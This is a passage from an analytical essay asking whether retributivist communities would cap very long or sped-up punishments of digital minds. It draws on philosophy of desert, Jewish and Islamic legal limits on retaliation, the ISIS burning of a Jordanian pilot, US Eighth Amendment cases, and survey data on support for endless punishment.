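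A 1,000-year sentence would last twice as long as Leon's transformation. Khoury and Matheson do not say how fast blame should fall as connections weaken, but a simple model shows why length matters. Suppose that a prisoner loses 1% of the remaining connections each year and that desert falls in step:

| Years since the crime | Share of connections left |
|---|---|
| 30 | 74% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |
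| 1,000 | 0.004% |

If a murderer changes over time and deserves 1% less punishment each year than the year before, they would still be mostly the person who committed the murder throughout a 30-year sentence, but would deserve almost none of the second half of a 1,000-year sentence. Even a murderer who at first deserved endless punishment would deserve the equivalent of only 100 full years, because 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … adds up to 100.

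The 1% figure is invented, and prisoners in an unvarying cell might change more slowly than free people. Khoury and Matheson cite a study of personality from age 14 to 77, which suggests that many people change a good deal even within an ordinary lifetime.

### Is being the same person enough?

Clarke replies that Leon still has a serious flaw, since he has committed mass murder. The guilt belongs to the person, who survives the change. If blame were fitting only while the wrongdoer kept the bad attitudes behind the wrong, nobody could fittingly blame Hitler now, because a dead man has no attitudes. Khoury and Matheson would say only that Hitler was blameworthy while he lived, which Clarke thinks is mistaken.

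Carlsson offers another counterexample, in which a wrongdoer takes a pill that removes the flaw, purely to escape blame. The pill works, but the wrongdoer still seems blameworthy. Khoury and Matheson's theory can also be too harsh. Someone who feels guilty, asks for forgiveness and honestly tries to reform may still fail to get rid of the flaw, and on their theory this person stays as blameworthy as before.

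These are good objections to a theory of blame, but they are weaker in an argument about prison. Clarke himself thinks that the dead, if they no longer exist, do not deserve to suffer, so the Hitler example cannot show that desert of punishment survives every change. Khoury and Matheson also point out that punishing Leon is harder to defend than merely thinking badly of him. The pill case may be persuasive partly because the wrongdoer, unlike Leon, was scheming.

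A retributivist can consistently hold that an offender deserves the same punishment for as long as he remains the same person, however much his character changes. Many people want to see a concentration-camp guard tried when investigators find him living under another name half a century later, and would not change their minds on hearing that he had become kind. Khoury and Matheson attribute mixed feelings about such cases partly to doubt about whether the person has really changed. That may be right, but it will not persuade anyone who has no mixed feelings. A community that believes desert survives a change of character undiminished has no reason to shorten a sentence because the prisoner has changed.

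### A prisoner held unchanged

A digital prison might try to get around the argument from change by restoring the prisoner every morning to the state of mind in which they committed the murder, so that no connection ever weakened. Khoury and Matheson accept that blameworthiness stays at its original level when nothing relevant about a person changes, so under their theory this prisoner's blameworthiness would not diminish.

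But restoring the prisoner each morning only prevents change from reducing the punishment they deserve. Serving the sentence still reduces it, so a murderer who deserved 30 years would have served them after about 11,000 days. Someone might object that a prisoner who remembers only today has served only a day. But a kidnapper who held someone for 30 years and wiped their memory every night would have taken 30 years from them, and the prisoner's days should count in the same way.

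It is also doubtful that a jailer can preserve a prisoner's desert through daily resets. If a murderer still deserves punishment after taking a pill that removes the flaw, it is hard to see why the state should be able to preserve desert by locking the flaw in place. Anyone who agrees with Parfit could ask what the prisoner would have become without the resets and reduce the sentence accordingly. Anyone who punishes to send the offender a message would object that this prisoner can never consider it for longer than a day.

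A digital mind running fast enough could serve a 1,000-year sentence in less than a day, leaving the judge no chance to notice any change in the prisoner. The court could pause the computer after every subjective decade and hold a hearing, which would not lengthen the sentence the prisoner experiences. A community that thought change reduced desert would have little excuse for not holding these hearings.

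### Punishing an innocent person

So far the prisoner has been guilty. Samuel Gross and colleagues estimated in 2014 that about 4% of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent. If courts make the same proportion of mistakes in the standard case, the expected amount of undeserved punishment per convict is the error rate times the length of the sentence:

0.04 × 30 years = 1.2 years

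0.04 × 1,000 years = 40 years

If four of every 100 people convicted of murder are innocent, those four would serve all the undeserved years, which total 120 under 30-year sentences and 4,000 under 1,000-year sentences. With unending sentences, the expected amount of undeserved punishment is infinite at any error rate above zero.

For negative retributivists, who see no value in deserved suffering as such, this is a strong argument for shorter sentences. Positive retributivists can reply that each extra year also has a 96% chance of being served by someone who deserves it. If *a* is again the loss from an undeserved year and *b* the loss from failing to impose a deserved one, an extra year is worth imposing when 0.04*a* is less than 0.96*b*, that is, when *a* is less than 24 times *b*.

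The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone said it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we use that ratio to weigh deserved years of punishment against undeserved ones, each extra year is justified. Benjamin Franklin preferred a ratio of a hundred to one, which would rule out each extra year, but also the first year of any sentence. The risk of convicting the wrong person therefore gives a positive retributivist no special reason to choose 30 years over 1,000, unless each undeserved year is worse than the last. That seems plausible, and Kagan's steepening slopes have the same effect, but a community could deny it.

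The better argument is that long sentences in ordinary prisons leave time to find mistakes. New evidence or a witness who admits to lying can free an innocent prisoner ten years into a 30-year sentence. No lawyer could free a prisoner in time if 1,000 subjective years passed in less than nine hours. A court could instead run the first few subjective years and then pause the prisoner for several calendar decades while evidence came to light. Running the whole sentence at once would give up the chance to correct mistakes, and the only benefit would be speed.

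### Leaning towards leniency

Courts can also be wrong about how much a guilty person deserves, and here length makes a clear difference. The political scientist Göran Duus-Otterström (2013) argues in *Why Retributivists Should Endorse Leniency in Punishment* that even people who want offenders to get what they deserve should prefer the milder sentence when they are unsure what that is. His argument has two premises:

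1. Punishing someone too much is worse than punishing them too little.
2. The more severe a sentence is, the more likely it is to be too much.

How lenient a court should be depends on how much worse overpunishment is than underpunishment. If *p* is the chance that another year would be undeserved, *a* is the badness of imposing an undeserved year, and *b* is the badness of omitting a deserved one, then imposing the year has an expected loss of *p* × *a* and omitting it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *b*. The court should therefore stop adding years when *p* reaches *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 25% if overpunishment is three times as bad, and about 9% if it is ten times as bad.

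Suppose a community thinks there is a 70% chance that murder deserves 1,000 years and a 30% chance that it deserves 30. Suppose also that a year of overpunishment is three times as bad as a year of underpunishment. A 1,000-year sentence has a 30% chance of being 970 years too long, so its expected loss is 0.3 × 970 × 3, or 873. A 30-year sentence has a 70% chance of being 970 years too short, so its expected loss is 0.7 × 970, or 679. The community should therefore choose 30 years, even though it thinks murder probably deserves 1,000.

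This argument seems the most useful of the arguments from uncertainty to neighbours who want a cap, because it requires only some doubt and a view about which mistake is worse. Most people who accept the ban on excess already hold that view. The argument fails against a community that has no doubt, or one that follows Kagan in thinking that excessive punishment of very vicious people is hardly bad at all.

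In *Retributivism and Severity*, Duus-Otterström (2024) defends a version of *lex talionis* as a theoretical solution to the problem of how much to punish, but says that the practical problem remains. Digital prisons would probably make that problem harder, because no court has experience of how much a prisoner loses in a sped-up year.

Yost (2021), in *Lowering the Boom*, thinks Duus-Otterström's argument has shortcomings but reaches a similar conclusion. Yost relies on a principle close to parsimony, which requires a state to pursue its aims by the least invasive means. A judge who is unsure which sentence fits best should be just as confident in a slightly shorter sentence as in their first choice, and so must impose the shorter one. Repeating this reasoning does not reduce every sentence to nothing, because a judge can be unsure about the exact sentence and still be sure that some sentences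 are too short.

Yost also thinks that a judge cannot reasonably be confident in a very wide range of sentences, such as anything from probation to 20 years for an aggravated battery. A court that thought every sentence from 30 to 1,000 years fitted a murder would have even less reason for confidence. But Yost takes his principle from liberal political morality, which a retributivist community may reject, whereas retributivists can accept Duus-Otterström's premises on retributivist grounds.

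### Doubts that better evidence would not remove

A society of digital minds might convict far fewer innocent people, since computers could record everything its members did. If only one conviction in 100,000 were mistaken, a 1,000-year sentence would carry less than four days of expected undeserved punishment. Even an error rate of about one in 830 would bring the figure for a 1,000-year sentence down to 1.2 years, the same as for a 30-year sentence at Gross's rate. Wrongful conviction would then be a weak argument against very long sentences, provided the records could be trusted. Someone able to edit minds might be able to plant a memory of a murder or alter the log that showed who committed it.

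Even perfect records would settle only some of what a retributivist court needs to know. Kolber lists nine claims that a typical retributivist must believe in order to justify a particular punishment:

1. People have the free will that moral responsibility requires.
2. Wrongdoers deserve to suffer or be punished.
3. Courts can find out enough about a person's life to judge what they deserve.
4. The state may impose deserved punishment.
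5. This defendant did what the prosecution alleges.
6. The act was morally wrong.
7. The police and the courts behaved justly enough.
8. The costs do not grossly exceed the value of giving this offender what they deserve.
9. The sentence is proportionate, or at least not disproportionate.

Someone who is 95% sure of each claim, given the ones before it, is only 63% sure that the punishment is justified. Kolber thinks this is much too low for people who demand proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. Perfect evidence about what the defendant did would raise confidence in the fifth claim to 100%, but overall confidence only to 66%.

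Doubt about free will alone can add many expected undeserved years to a long sentence. In a survey that Kolber cites, 12% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that people lack free will. A community that gave this view a 12% chance, and thought that nobody could deserve punishment without free will, would impose 3.6 expected undeserved years with each 30-year sentence and 120 with each 1,000-year sentence. The 120 years are three times the 40 expected from wrongful convictions at Gross's rate, and proof of guilt, such as a recording of the murder, would not reduce them.

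Doubts about responsibility could be greater for minds that somebody designed. Kolber describes a thought experiment by Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen about a criminal, Mr. Puppet. A scientist chose all of Mr. Puppet's genes and scripted every important event in his life to make him exactly the person he is. Greene and Cohen think that he is not responsible for his crime, and that other people are not responsible for theirs either, because they control their genes and upbringing no more than he does. Most philosophers resist extending the conclusion to everyone. But an engineer who built a digital mind and chose its training could resemble that scientist quite closely, and even people who are sure that humans are responsible might doubt that such a mind is.

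Kolber's argument may prove too much. He says that the only way to be quite confident of not overpunishing is to punish far less than seems right, perhaps by giving murderers two months. Few retributivists will accept that. *What Unconditional Credence in Individual Desert Claims Does Retributivism Require?*, a reply to Kolber, challenges his assumption that retributivists must be highly confident that each individual deserves punishment. A positive retributivist can add that letting a murderer off with two months also risks a serious injustice.

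Retributivists can reject Kolber's standard and still accept that doubt matters more when more is at stake. Someone who is fairly sure that murderers deserve punishment may reasonably support a 30-year sentence but hesitate over a 1,000-year one. Kolber has little to say to people who are almost certain of all nine claims, except that he doubts their confidence is reasonable. A religious community might well have that confidence in its principles, but it could still distrust its judges, as Islamic jurists did when they told courts to avoid imposing certain fixed penalties in cases of doubt.

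## Religious and legal codes that limit their own punishments

Islamic jurists told courts to withhold punishment in cases of doubt, even though they believed God had ordained the penalties. Interpreters of several other codes also believed in retribution but restrained it. These codes are probably the best evidence of how a retributivist community treats its own limits on punishment. They differ in the reasons their jurists gave for restraint and in what happened when someone in power wanted to punish more.

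### The price of an eye

The eye-for-an-eye formula appears three times in the Torah, the first five books of the Hebrew Bible. In Exodus it follows a case in which brawling men injure a pregnant woman. In Leviticus it covers anyone who injures a neighbour, and in Deuteronomy it sets the penalty for a witness who lies to get someone else convicted. The Abdorrahman Boroumand Foundation's *Lex Talionis* (2017), a survey of Jewish, Christian and Islamic law, interprets the formula as a limit on vengeance that also confined punishment to the person responsible. The older Babylonian laws of Hammurabi sometimes punished innocent people. If a badly built house collapsed and killed the owner's son, the builder's son was put to death. Babylonian penalties also varied with the victim's rank. In an example from *An Eye for an Eye* (2024), a man who destroyed a nobleman's eye lost his own, but one who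 destroyed a commoner's eye paid a fine.

The rabbis of the Talmud, a collection of Jewish legal debate, held that an offender who destroyed someone's eye should pay money instead of losing his own. Hadran's *Bava Kamma 84* translates their discussion, in which they openly reject several of their own proofs for this rule.

Rabbi Shimon ben Yohai asked what a court could do to a blind man who blinded somebody else. The man has no sight to lose, and Leviticus demands one law for everyone, so ben Yohai concluded that everyone must pay money. The other sages answered that a court could blind the offenders who can see and let the rest go. Abaye argued that blinding could be excessive, because a court may take an eye for an eye but not an eye and a life, and a frail man might die while the court was blinding him. The sages answered that the court could first judge whether he would survive, as it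 did before a flogging, and accept his death if he died anyway. They did not reject the last proof they offered, which was that the word translated as "for" in "an eye for an eye" also appears in a law that makes a rapist pay his victim's father.

Abaye wanted to rule out any punishment that might accidentally exceed the crime, but his colleagues would not go that far. A community that shared his colleagues' view could impose a sped-up sentence based on its best estimate of what the prisoner would lose, and accept that the estimate might be wrong.

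Later readers disagree about what the payment replaces. Yeshivat Har Etzion sets out a reading in which the offender still deserves to lose the limb, and the money is a ransom for it. My Jewish Learning's *Bava Kamma 84* describes a view on which no earthly court can enforce the literal penalty, but Heaven will exact retribution for as long as the injured person cries out. Both readings limit what the court may do without changing what the offender deserves, much as Reiman does with torture.

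Not every ancient Jew accepted the substitution of money for bodily punishment. The first-century historian Josephus wrote that an offender should lose the same limb as the victim, unless the victim agreed to take money. Rabbi Eliezer held that the verse meant an actual eye, but later rabbis interpreted him as also meaning money, with the court valuing the offender's eye instead of the victim's. If Josephus described real practice, the law became much milder while its wording stayed the same. A community may be able to punish less than its scripture seems to demand without renouncing that scripture.

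The rabbis did not extend this leniency to murder. The Torah forbids courts to accept a ransom for a murderer's life, so the penalty would ordinarily be death. The rabbis limited its use through procedure, requiring two eyewitnesses and a warning before the crime. According to the Mishnah, the oldest part of the Talmud, a court that executed one person in seven years was called destructive. Rabbis Tarfon and Akiva said that if they had been members, the court would never have executed anybody. Another rabbi replied that this would have increased the number of murderers. Jewish courts had by then lost the power to execute, so the rabbis' restraint had little practical effect.

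The limits also had exceptions. The Mishnah allows a court to imprison a murderer it cannot convict for lack of proper witnesses, and to feed him scant bread and water. The Talmud allows courts to flog and execute people outside the law when the times require it. It gives the example of a man who was stoned by a court for riding a horse on the Sabbath, although he did not deserve that penalty.

### Forty lashes

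Deuteronomy 25 allows a judge to have a guilty man flogged with as many strokes as his offence warrants, up to forty. The limit is the same for every offence, so it can be lower than what an offender deserves. Someone who deserved sixty strokes would still get forty. The stated reason for the limit is to keep the offender from being degraded in the eyes of his fellow Israelites.

The rabbis lowered the limit to 39 lashes, the number Saint Paul writes that he received five times. Courts also judged how many strokes an offender's body could stand and reduced the sentence to match. The officer who flogged him was not liable if the man died within that number, but had to go into exile as a killer if he added a single stroke and the man died. This rule is a practical counterpart to Hegel's remark that one lash too many is an injustice. The rabbis also noticed that the verse calls the offender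 a brother once the flogging is over, which fits the idea that serving a sentence discharges the debt.

A court could respect the limit on lashes and still impose 1,000 years in a digital prison. Checking the offender's strength would protect nobody if the jailer could restore a damaged prisoner from a backup. The reason for the limit, preventing degradation, also applies to imprisonment, since people can lose their community's respect in a cell as well as at a whipping post. But if degradation depends on other people watching, a sentence that a computer runs in private might not count as degrading.

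### Retaliation, pardon and doubt in Islamic law

The Quran repeats the Torah's formula in verse 5:45 and adds that anyone who forgoes retaliation as an act of charity atones for their own sins. Verse 42:40 allows an injury to be repaid with an equal one but promises God's reward to whoever pardons and makes peace. Verse 16:126 limits believers who punish to the equivalent of what they suffered, and says that patience is better. Traditional accounts connect this verse with the battle of Uhud in 625. They say that Muhammad found his uncle Hamza's mutilated body there and swore to mutilate many of the enemy in revenge, but then gave up the plan and forbade mutilation.

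Equal retaliation is therefore a maximum, and believers have a religious reason to take less, which Moore's kind of retributivist lacks. But the choice belongs to the victim's side. Lange (2020) explains in *Torture and Public Executions in the Islamic Middle Period (11th-15th Centuries)* that the family of someone killed intentionally may demand execution, claim blood money or pardon the killer. The verses praise pardon without requiring it, so they reduce punishment below the maximum only when they persuade families.

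Jurists set a firmer limit for injuries, allowing retaliation only where a court could reproduce the injury exactly. A hand severed at the wrist qualified, because the joint marks where to cut. A broken bone or a stab wound to the belly generally did not, because nobody could guarantee that the second injury would be no worse than the first. The offender paid compensation instead. Unlike Abaye's colleagues, these jurists treated the risk of excess as reason enough to give up the punishment. By their reasoning, a court sentencing a digital mind would have to prove that the punishment did not exceed the crime. It could hardly show that 1,000 subjective years equal one murder, but it could not show this for 30 years either, and a jurist might reply that the equal punishment for a killing is to kill the offender.

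For a few offences, such as brigandage and illegal sexual intercourse, the penalties come directly from the Quran or from the reported sayings of Muhammad, so a ruler who acquired a digital prison would have no authority to make them harsher. Jurists also made these penalties very hard to impose by defining the offences narrowly, accepting repentance, requiring four eyewitnesses to illegal intercourse, and holding that doubt averts a fixed penalty. Lange suggests that they may have been trying to limit the state's violence, and finds that reports of judges supervising fixed penalties are exceedingly rare. But these rules affect only whether an offender suffers the penalty, and do not make it milder for someone whose guilt is beyond doubt.

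For most other offences, judges chose the punishment themselves. Most classical jurists held that it had to be less than the mildest fixed penalty, which meant fewer than forty lashes.

### How rulers got round the jurists

These limits applied to judges, but rulers often punished people without observing them. Under the Seljuqs and Mamluks, who ruled much of the Middle East between the 11th and 16th centuries, jurisdiction over discretionary penalties gradually shifted to military courts. Writers of advice for princes encouraged severity. One warned that without punishment men would devour one another, and another held that tolerance could not reform wicked people. In 1214 a Seljuq sultan had the captured ruler of Sinope hung upside down in front of the city and tortured until the defenders agreed to talk. Lange notes that such acts had no basis in religious law, because jurists of the time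 universally rejected torture.

From the 12th century, jurists also increasingly let the public good override the limit on discretionary punishment. Ibn Abidin, a Syrian jurist who died in 1836, allowed the execution of some religious innovators on that ground. Ibn Taymiyya and Ibn Qayyim al-Jawziyya, who doubted that an endless hell could be just, both accepted torture in judicial investigations.

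In each of these cases, people in power set a retributive limit aside for a purpose that had little to do with desert. The sultan tortured a captive to win a siege, the advice writers wanted order, and the Talmud's emergency powers were for the needs of the time. A community that punished only because offenders deserve it would have less reason to make such exceptions. But most communities also want to prevent crime, and one that could frighten its members with 1,000-year sentences would be tempted to set the limit aside too.

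Reinterpretation made the Torah's penalty for injuries milder, but in Islamic law it weakened a protection. Classical jurists condemned torture by associating it with mutilation, which was prohibited. The Egyptian jurist Ibn al-Humam, who died in 1457, narrowed the definition of mutilation to cutting off limbs and similar acts with lasting effects. Under his definition, a court that put a digital mind through months of agony and then restored it undamaged would not have mutilated it.

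### The burning of Muath al-Kasasbeh

The Islamic State (ISIS) captured Muath al-Kasasbeh, a Jordanian pilot in the US-led air campaign against it, after his plane crashed in northern Syria in December 2014. On 3 February 2015 ISIS released a video of its fighters burning him alive in a cage. Shanahan (2015), in *There's method to Islamic State's pure madness*, interprets the staging as a claim of equal retaliation. The film shows al-Kasasbeh walking through bombed ruins, and after the fire a heavy vehicle covers his body with rubble, so that his death resembles those of people trapped in burning buildings. Astro Awani's *Islamic State says immolation was justified* reports that ISIS radio called the killing punishment for burning Muslims with the fire of his plane.

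The obstacle for ISIS was a hadith, a reported saying of Muhammad, that only God punishes with fire. Its clerics had an answer ready in a fatwa, or legal opinion, which MEMRI's *ISIS Issues Fatwa To Justify Burning Of Jordanian Pilot* (2015) dates to 20 January, two weeks before the video. In the translation in *Islamic State Justification for Burning Alive* (2015), they make three arguments:

- The saying teaches humility and is not an absolute prohibition.
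- One of Muhammad's companions burned apostates, and Muhammad himself put out the eyes of men from Urayna with heated iron.
- Even if fire is normally forbidden, retaliation makes it permissible.

The third argument, that *lex talionis* overrides a bar on cruelty, is older than ISIS. MEMRI's *Fatwa On Qatari Government Website* (2015) translates a 2009 ruling that burning is generally forbidden, but that some scholars would execute a murderer by the method he used. The ruling cites a 14th-century handbook by the jurist Khalil ibn Ishaq, who included death by fire. But Khalil ruled out killing by intoxication or sodomy, whatever the murderer had done, and another fatwa on the same website allows equal retaliation only if the method is not itself forbidden. So even this literal tradition has an exception much like Kant's refusal to punish rape with rape, though its scholars disagree about whether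 the exception covers fire.

Many Muslim clerics rejected the killing on Islamic grounds. Wilson Center's *Muslims Condemn ISIS Killing of Jordanian Pilot* quotes Saudi Arabia's grand mufti and the Saudi cleric Salman al-Odah, who both said that only God punishes with fire. In RAND's *Experts React to ISIS's Gruesome Execution of Jordanian Pilot* (2015), the analyst Jonah Blank also cites a specific prohibition in the hadith. *Burning to Death* retells the story behind it, in which the caliph Ali burned some apostates and Muhammad's cousin Ibn Abbas said he would not have done so, because the Prophet had told people not to punish with God's punishment. In fuller versions Ibn Abbas adds that he would have killed them anyway, so he objected to the method and did not think the apostates deserved less than death.

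Anchassi and Gleave (2024), in *Aḥlām al-Naṣr and the Islamic State’s Justification for Execution by Burning*, report that even the jihadist scholar Abu Muhammad al-Maqdisi condemned the burning. They describe a tract in which the ISIS writer al-Naṣr exploited medieval disagreements to argue that Muhammad never prohibited execution by burning, and presented it as a necessary evil in a world of missiles, napalm and cluster bombs.

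Hassan Hassan, an analyst quoted by Astro Awani, pointed out that it was unclear whom the pilot or his country had burned, and equal retaliation requires a known wrong. If al-Kasasbeh had burned nobody, burning him broke the rule of equal retaliation that ISIS invoked. If he had burned several people, his death by fire would not have exceeded the wrong, and only the separate ban on punishment by fire would have protected him.

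Some of the critics favored harsh punishment themselves. DW's *Muslim cleric calls for maiming 'IS' militants* (2015) reports that Ahmed al-Tayeb, the head of Egypt's al-Azhar, wanted the killers executed, crucified or maimed. Abu Sayaf, a Jordanian Salafist cleric, seemed willing to accept the claim of retaliation but asked why ISIS had filmed the killing so shockingly. Jordan's army promised a punishment "proportionate to the magnitude of the tragedy". Human Rights Watch's *Jordan’s Executions Are Not the Answer to ISIS Brutality* (2015) reports that Jordan executed two Iraqis hours after the video appeared. Both had long been on death row and could not have taken part in the burning, so if the executions were the promised response, they were proportionate to a crime that other people had committed.

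The video ends with a quotation from Ibn Taymiyya. The Conversation's *How to read the medieval scholar the Islamic State used* explains that in the original passage he allows Muslims to retaliate in war when the enemy has made a public spectacle of their people, but thinks it better not to. He then says exemplary punishment is justified if it deters unbelievers or draws them to Islam. ISIS quoted only the part about deterrence and conversion. It seems to have used retaliation to explain why it chose fire, while relying on deterrence to avoid his advice not to retaliate.

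Both sides drew on the same texts, and the scholars who forbade the burning were more numerous and far more eminent. But they had no authority over ISIS, which had its own committee of clerics. Even when a tradition clearly limits punishment and most of its experts endorse the limit, it may not bind a faction that controls its own courts and prisons.

### Justice Scalia on proportion and retribution

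The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids excessive bail, excessive fines, and cruel and unusual punishments. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), a man serving life without parole for possessing cocaine argued that his sentence was cruel because it was out of proportion to his crime. The US Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Justice Antonin Scalia argued that the amendment bans cruel methods of punishment but does not guarantee proportionate sentences, a view that only one other justice joined.

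Scalia traced the phrase "cruel and unusual" to England and the case of Titus Oates, whose lies about a Catholic plot had led to the execution of 15 people. At the trial in 1685, Lord Chief Justice Jeffreys complained that perjury no longer carried the death penalty, so the law hardly allowed a proportionate punishment. The court sentenced Oates to be whipped across London twice in three days, pilloried every year and imprisoned for life. Members of Parliament who protested called the sentence barbarous and unprecedented. Scalia found no complaint that Oates deserved less, and the historian Macaulay thought Oates's sufferings were trifling compared with his crimes. On this account, the phrase began as a protest against a punishment that Oates may well have deserved.

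Scalia also pointed out that several early state constitutions expressly required penalties to be in proportion to offences, while the Eighth Amendment contains no such wording. In 1790 the first Congress made forgery of federal securities punishable by hanging, the same penalty as for murder on the high seas. New Hampshire's constitution had warned against punishing all offences with the same severity, on the ground that it leads people to forget the real differences between crimes.

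In *Ewing v. California* (2003), twelve years after *Harmelin*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a sentence of 25 years to life for Gary Ewing, a repeat offender who had stolen three golf clubs worth nearly $1,200 in total. California had sentenced him under its "three strikes" law. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's leading opinion relied on the state's interest in deterring repeat felons and keeping them off the streets. Scalia agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He called proportionality "inherently a concept tied to the penological goal of retribution". He argued that once a court accepts that a sentence may also serve deterrence or public safety, it can no longer decide whether the sentence is lawful by comparing the crime with the penalty. He added that O'Connor had not convincingly shown that 25 years to life was proportionate to the theft of three golf clubs.

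Scalia used the link between proportion and retribution to reject a limit, but a retributivist community could use it to support one. He objected that the Constitution does not adopt any single theory of punishment. That objection would not apply to a community whose law adopted only retribution, and its courts could ask directly whether 1,000 years is too much for a murder. His other objection, that judges have no adequate standard for such comparisons and would impose their own values, would still apply. It raises the anchoring problem again and is harder to answer.

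Scalia probably tied proportionality too closely to retribution. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in *Ewing*, replied that judges have long weighed all the purposes of punishment when deciding whether a sentence is proportionate, and that they already make similar judgments about fines and bail. *Limiting Excessive Prison Sentences* (2008) finds at least two established principles of proportionality that do not depend on retribution. Parsimony would be an example.

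Writing proportion into the law does not guarantee that legislators will respect it. In *An eye for an eye*, Fish (2008) defends *lex talionis* as an early principle of restraint and notes that Canada's Criminal Code makes proportionality the fundamental principle of sentencing. Fish also examines the tension between that principle and Canada's growing use of mandatory minimum sentences.

### Unheard-of punishments

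At the Massachusetts convention of 1788, a critic of the new Constitution objected that Congress was "nowhere restrained from inventing the most cruel and unheard-of punishments". Scalia quoted the objection in *Harmelin* as evidence that Americans were worried about methods of punishment. On his reading, the Eighth Amendment bans cruel methods that are not in customary use. A judge could treat a sped-up digital sentence as a new method and, if it were cruel, forbid it even for a mass murderer. Another could treat it as imprisonment, which is customary, and set no limit on its length. A ban on unusual methods would also weaken as the method became common.

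Scalia accepted that some sentences are too extreme for any rational person to accept, but thought them "certain never to occur". A community that sincerely believed murder deserved 1,000 years in prison, and could impose that sentence, could prove him wrong. He also argued that excessive fines need more scrutiny than excessive prison terms because fines raise money for the state, while prisons cost it money. A cheap digital prison would weaken that contrast, and one whose prisoners worked could make a profit.

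The older religious limits have similar gaps because they were written for people with bodies and short lives. They restrict flogging, amputation and burning, but few concern the length of a prison sentence. They do show that people can believe firmly in retribution and still find their own reasons to restrain it. It is harder to judge how often that happens, since the best-known examples come from a few traditions whose scholars refined the rules over centuries. A new community might inherit the texts without the scholars, or pick the harshest precedents from a long record, as ISIS did.

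Some of the reasons for these rules would extend to digital punishment more easily than the rules themselves. Ibn Abbas was responding to a case of punishment by fire, but he reported a general instruction not to punish with God's punishment. A jurist who followed him could argue that this also bans a simulated hell, even one without flames. A court could reply that the hadith concerns only fire, or that a sentence of 1,000 years is not hell because it ends.

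## Whether retributivist communities would accept a cap

Theologians have generally treated hell as God's responsibility, but some people say that humans should create one if it does not exist. In a survey reported in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on how fanatics might use future technology, researchers asked 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia about this idea. They kept the answers of the 1,084 people who passed their checks for attention, honesty and consistency.

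### Support for building a hell

Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale. The table lists the statements in shortened form, with the share of "consistent and concerning" supporters for each.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If there is no hell, we should create one to punish all evil people forever | 11–14% | 19–25% |
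| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

To count as consistent and concerning, a person had to agree with the statement and say that the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain "forever", the last of 11 options. They also had to say that at least 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, deserves such pain forever.

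People who wanted to create hell scored somewhat higher on a test of sadism (a correlation of 0.25). They were also more likely to agree with statements used to measure fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37), such as that society should always uphold their core beliefs whether or not others agree. These correlations are modest, so many people who wanted to create hell are probably neither sadists nor fanatics.

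The researchers warn that answers to abstract hypothetical questions are unreliable, that paid online participants often hurry, and that their samples did not represent whole populations. Many people also contradicted themselves. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that people should create hell, but only 25% both agreed and chose "forever", and only 10.5% met all three conditions. Only 13% of the Pakistani participants had passed the checks.

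One reader questioned the quality of the data after noticing a table in which a quarter of Chinese participants seemed to think that at least 58% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. A researcher explained that the table included people who had failed the checks, and that the figure was 10% without them. The reader replied that such a large drop suggested many Chinese participants had answered carelessly, and that some of them had probably passed the checks. Another researcher answered that the main results hardly changed when the team put back everyone it had excluded, and that people clicking at random would rarely meet all three conditions.

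Someone clicking at random would meet all the conditions about 4% of the time, well below the figures for creating hell. They would have three chances in seven of agreeing with the statement and one in 11 of choosing "forever", and would almost always put the slider at 1% or more. Careless people do not always click at random, and someone who chose the last option every time would meet every condition, but the researchers would have excluded that person. They also asked what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life, and removed anyone whose two percentages added up to more than 110. It seems safe to conclude that a minority in each sample supports endless punishment. The differences between countries are much less certain, partly because the researchers did not recruit everyone through the same company.

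None of the questions asked about a particular crime or whether it is wrong to punish people more than they deserve. Someone could want Hitler to suffer forever and still think 30 years is enough for an ordinary murderer. People outside the "concerning" group did not all favour a low ceiling either, since one of the other options was "millions of years".

The question about duration is the most useful for judging support for a cap. Among British and American participants recruited through Prolific, 18–19% chose "forever", compared with 32–43% in the samples from the other four countries. So most people in each of these samples thought even the most evil person's agony should end or never begin.

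People can want a punishment without being willing to carry it out. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler, but is adamant that he would never want to act on it. The essay suggests that this gap between wish and action could become less reassuring if a powerful AI carried out whatever people asked for, because inflicting a punishment might then take no more effort than answering a survey.

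### How ordinary people choose sentences

The psychologist Kevin Carlsmith and his colleagues spent years studying what people's opinions about criminal sentences depend on. Asking people directly does not work well, because they tend to agree with every respectable reason for punishment and may not know which one influences them. The researchers therefore varied details of a crime that matter under one theory of punishment but not another, and looked at how the sentences people chose changed.

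In *Why Do We Punish?*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) compared desert and deterrence as motives for punishment. If people punish according to desert, they should be harsher on someone who embezzles to pay for a lavish life than on someone who embezzles the same sum to help the company's underpaid overseas workers. If they punish to deter, they should be harsher when a crime is hard to detect, since a punishment that is rarely imposed has to be severe to deter anyone. In one study, 336 people responded strongly to the seriousness of the offence and hardly at all to the chance of detection or how common the crime was. In another, 351 people said they strongly favoured deterrence, but the sentences they chose seemed to depend only on desert.

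In an earlier study, *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson compared desert with the wish to keep dangerous people locked up. The sentences people chose rose with the seriousness of the crime but did not change with the offender's likelihood of reoffending. This conflicts with Monahan and Ruggiero's finding that people thought likely reoffenders deserved several more years. The way researchers describe a case may explain part of the difference. Twardawski (2020), in *Is It All About Retribution?*, found that people's goals in punishing varied with which aspects of the crime stood out in the description.

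Other evidence supports Carlsmith's main result. In a 2006 experiment that Jaffe describes in *Why people punish*, Carlsmith let 42 mock jurors choose what they wanted to know about a crime, and 97% chose information relevant to retribution as the most useful for sentencing. *A Closer Look at an Eye for an Eye* describes three online studies in Western Europe designed to replicate his findings, and also concludes that people's sentences are mainly retributive.

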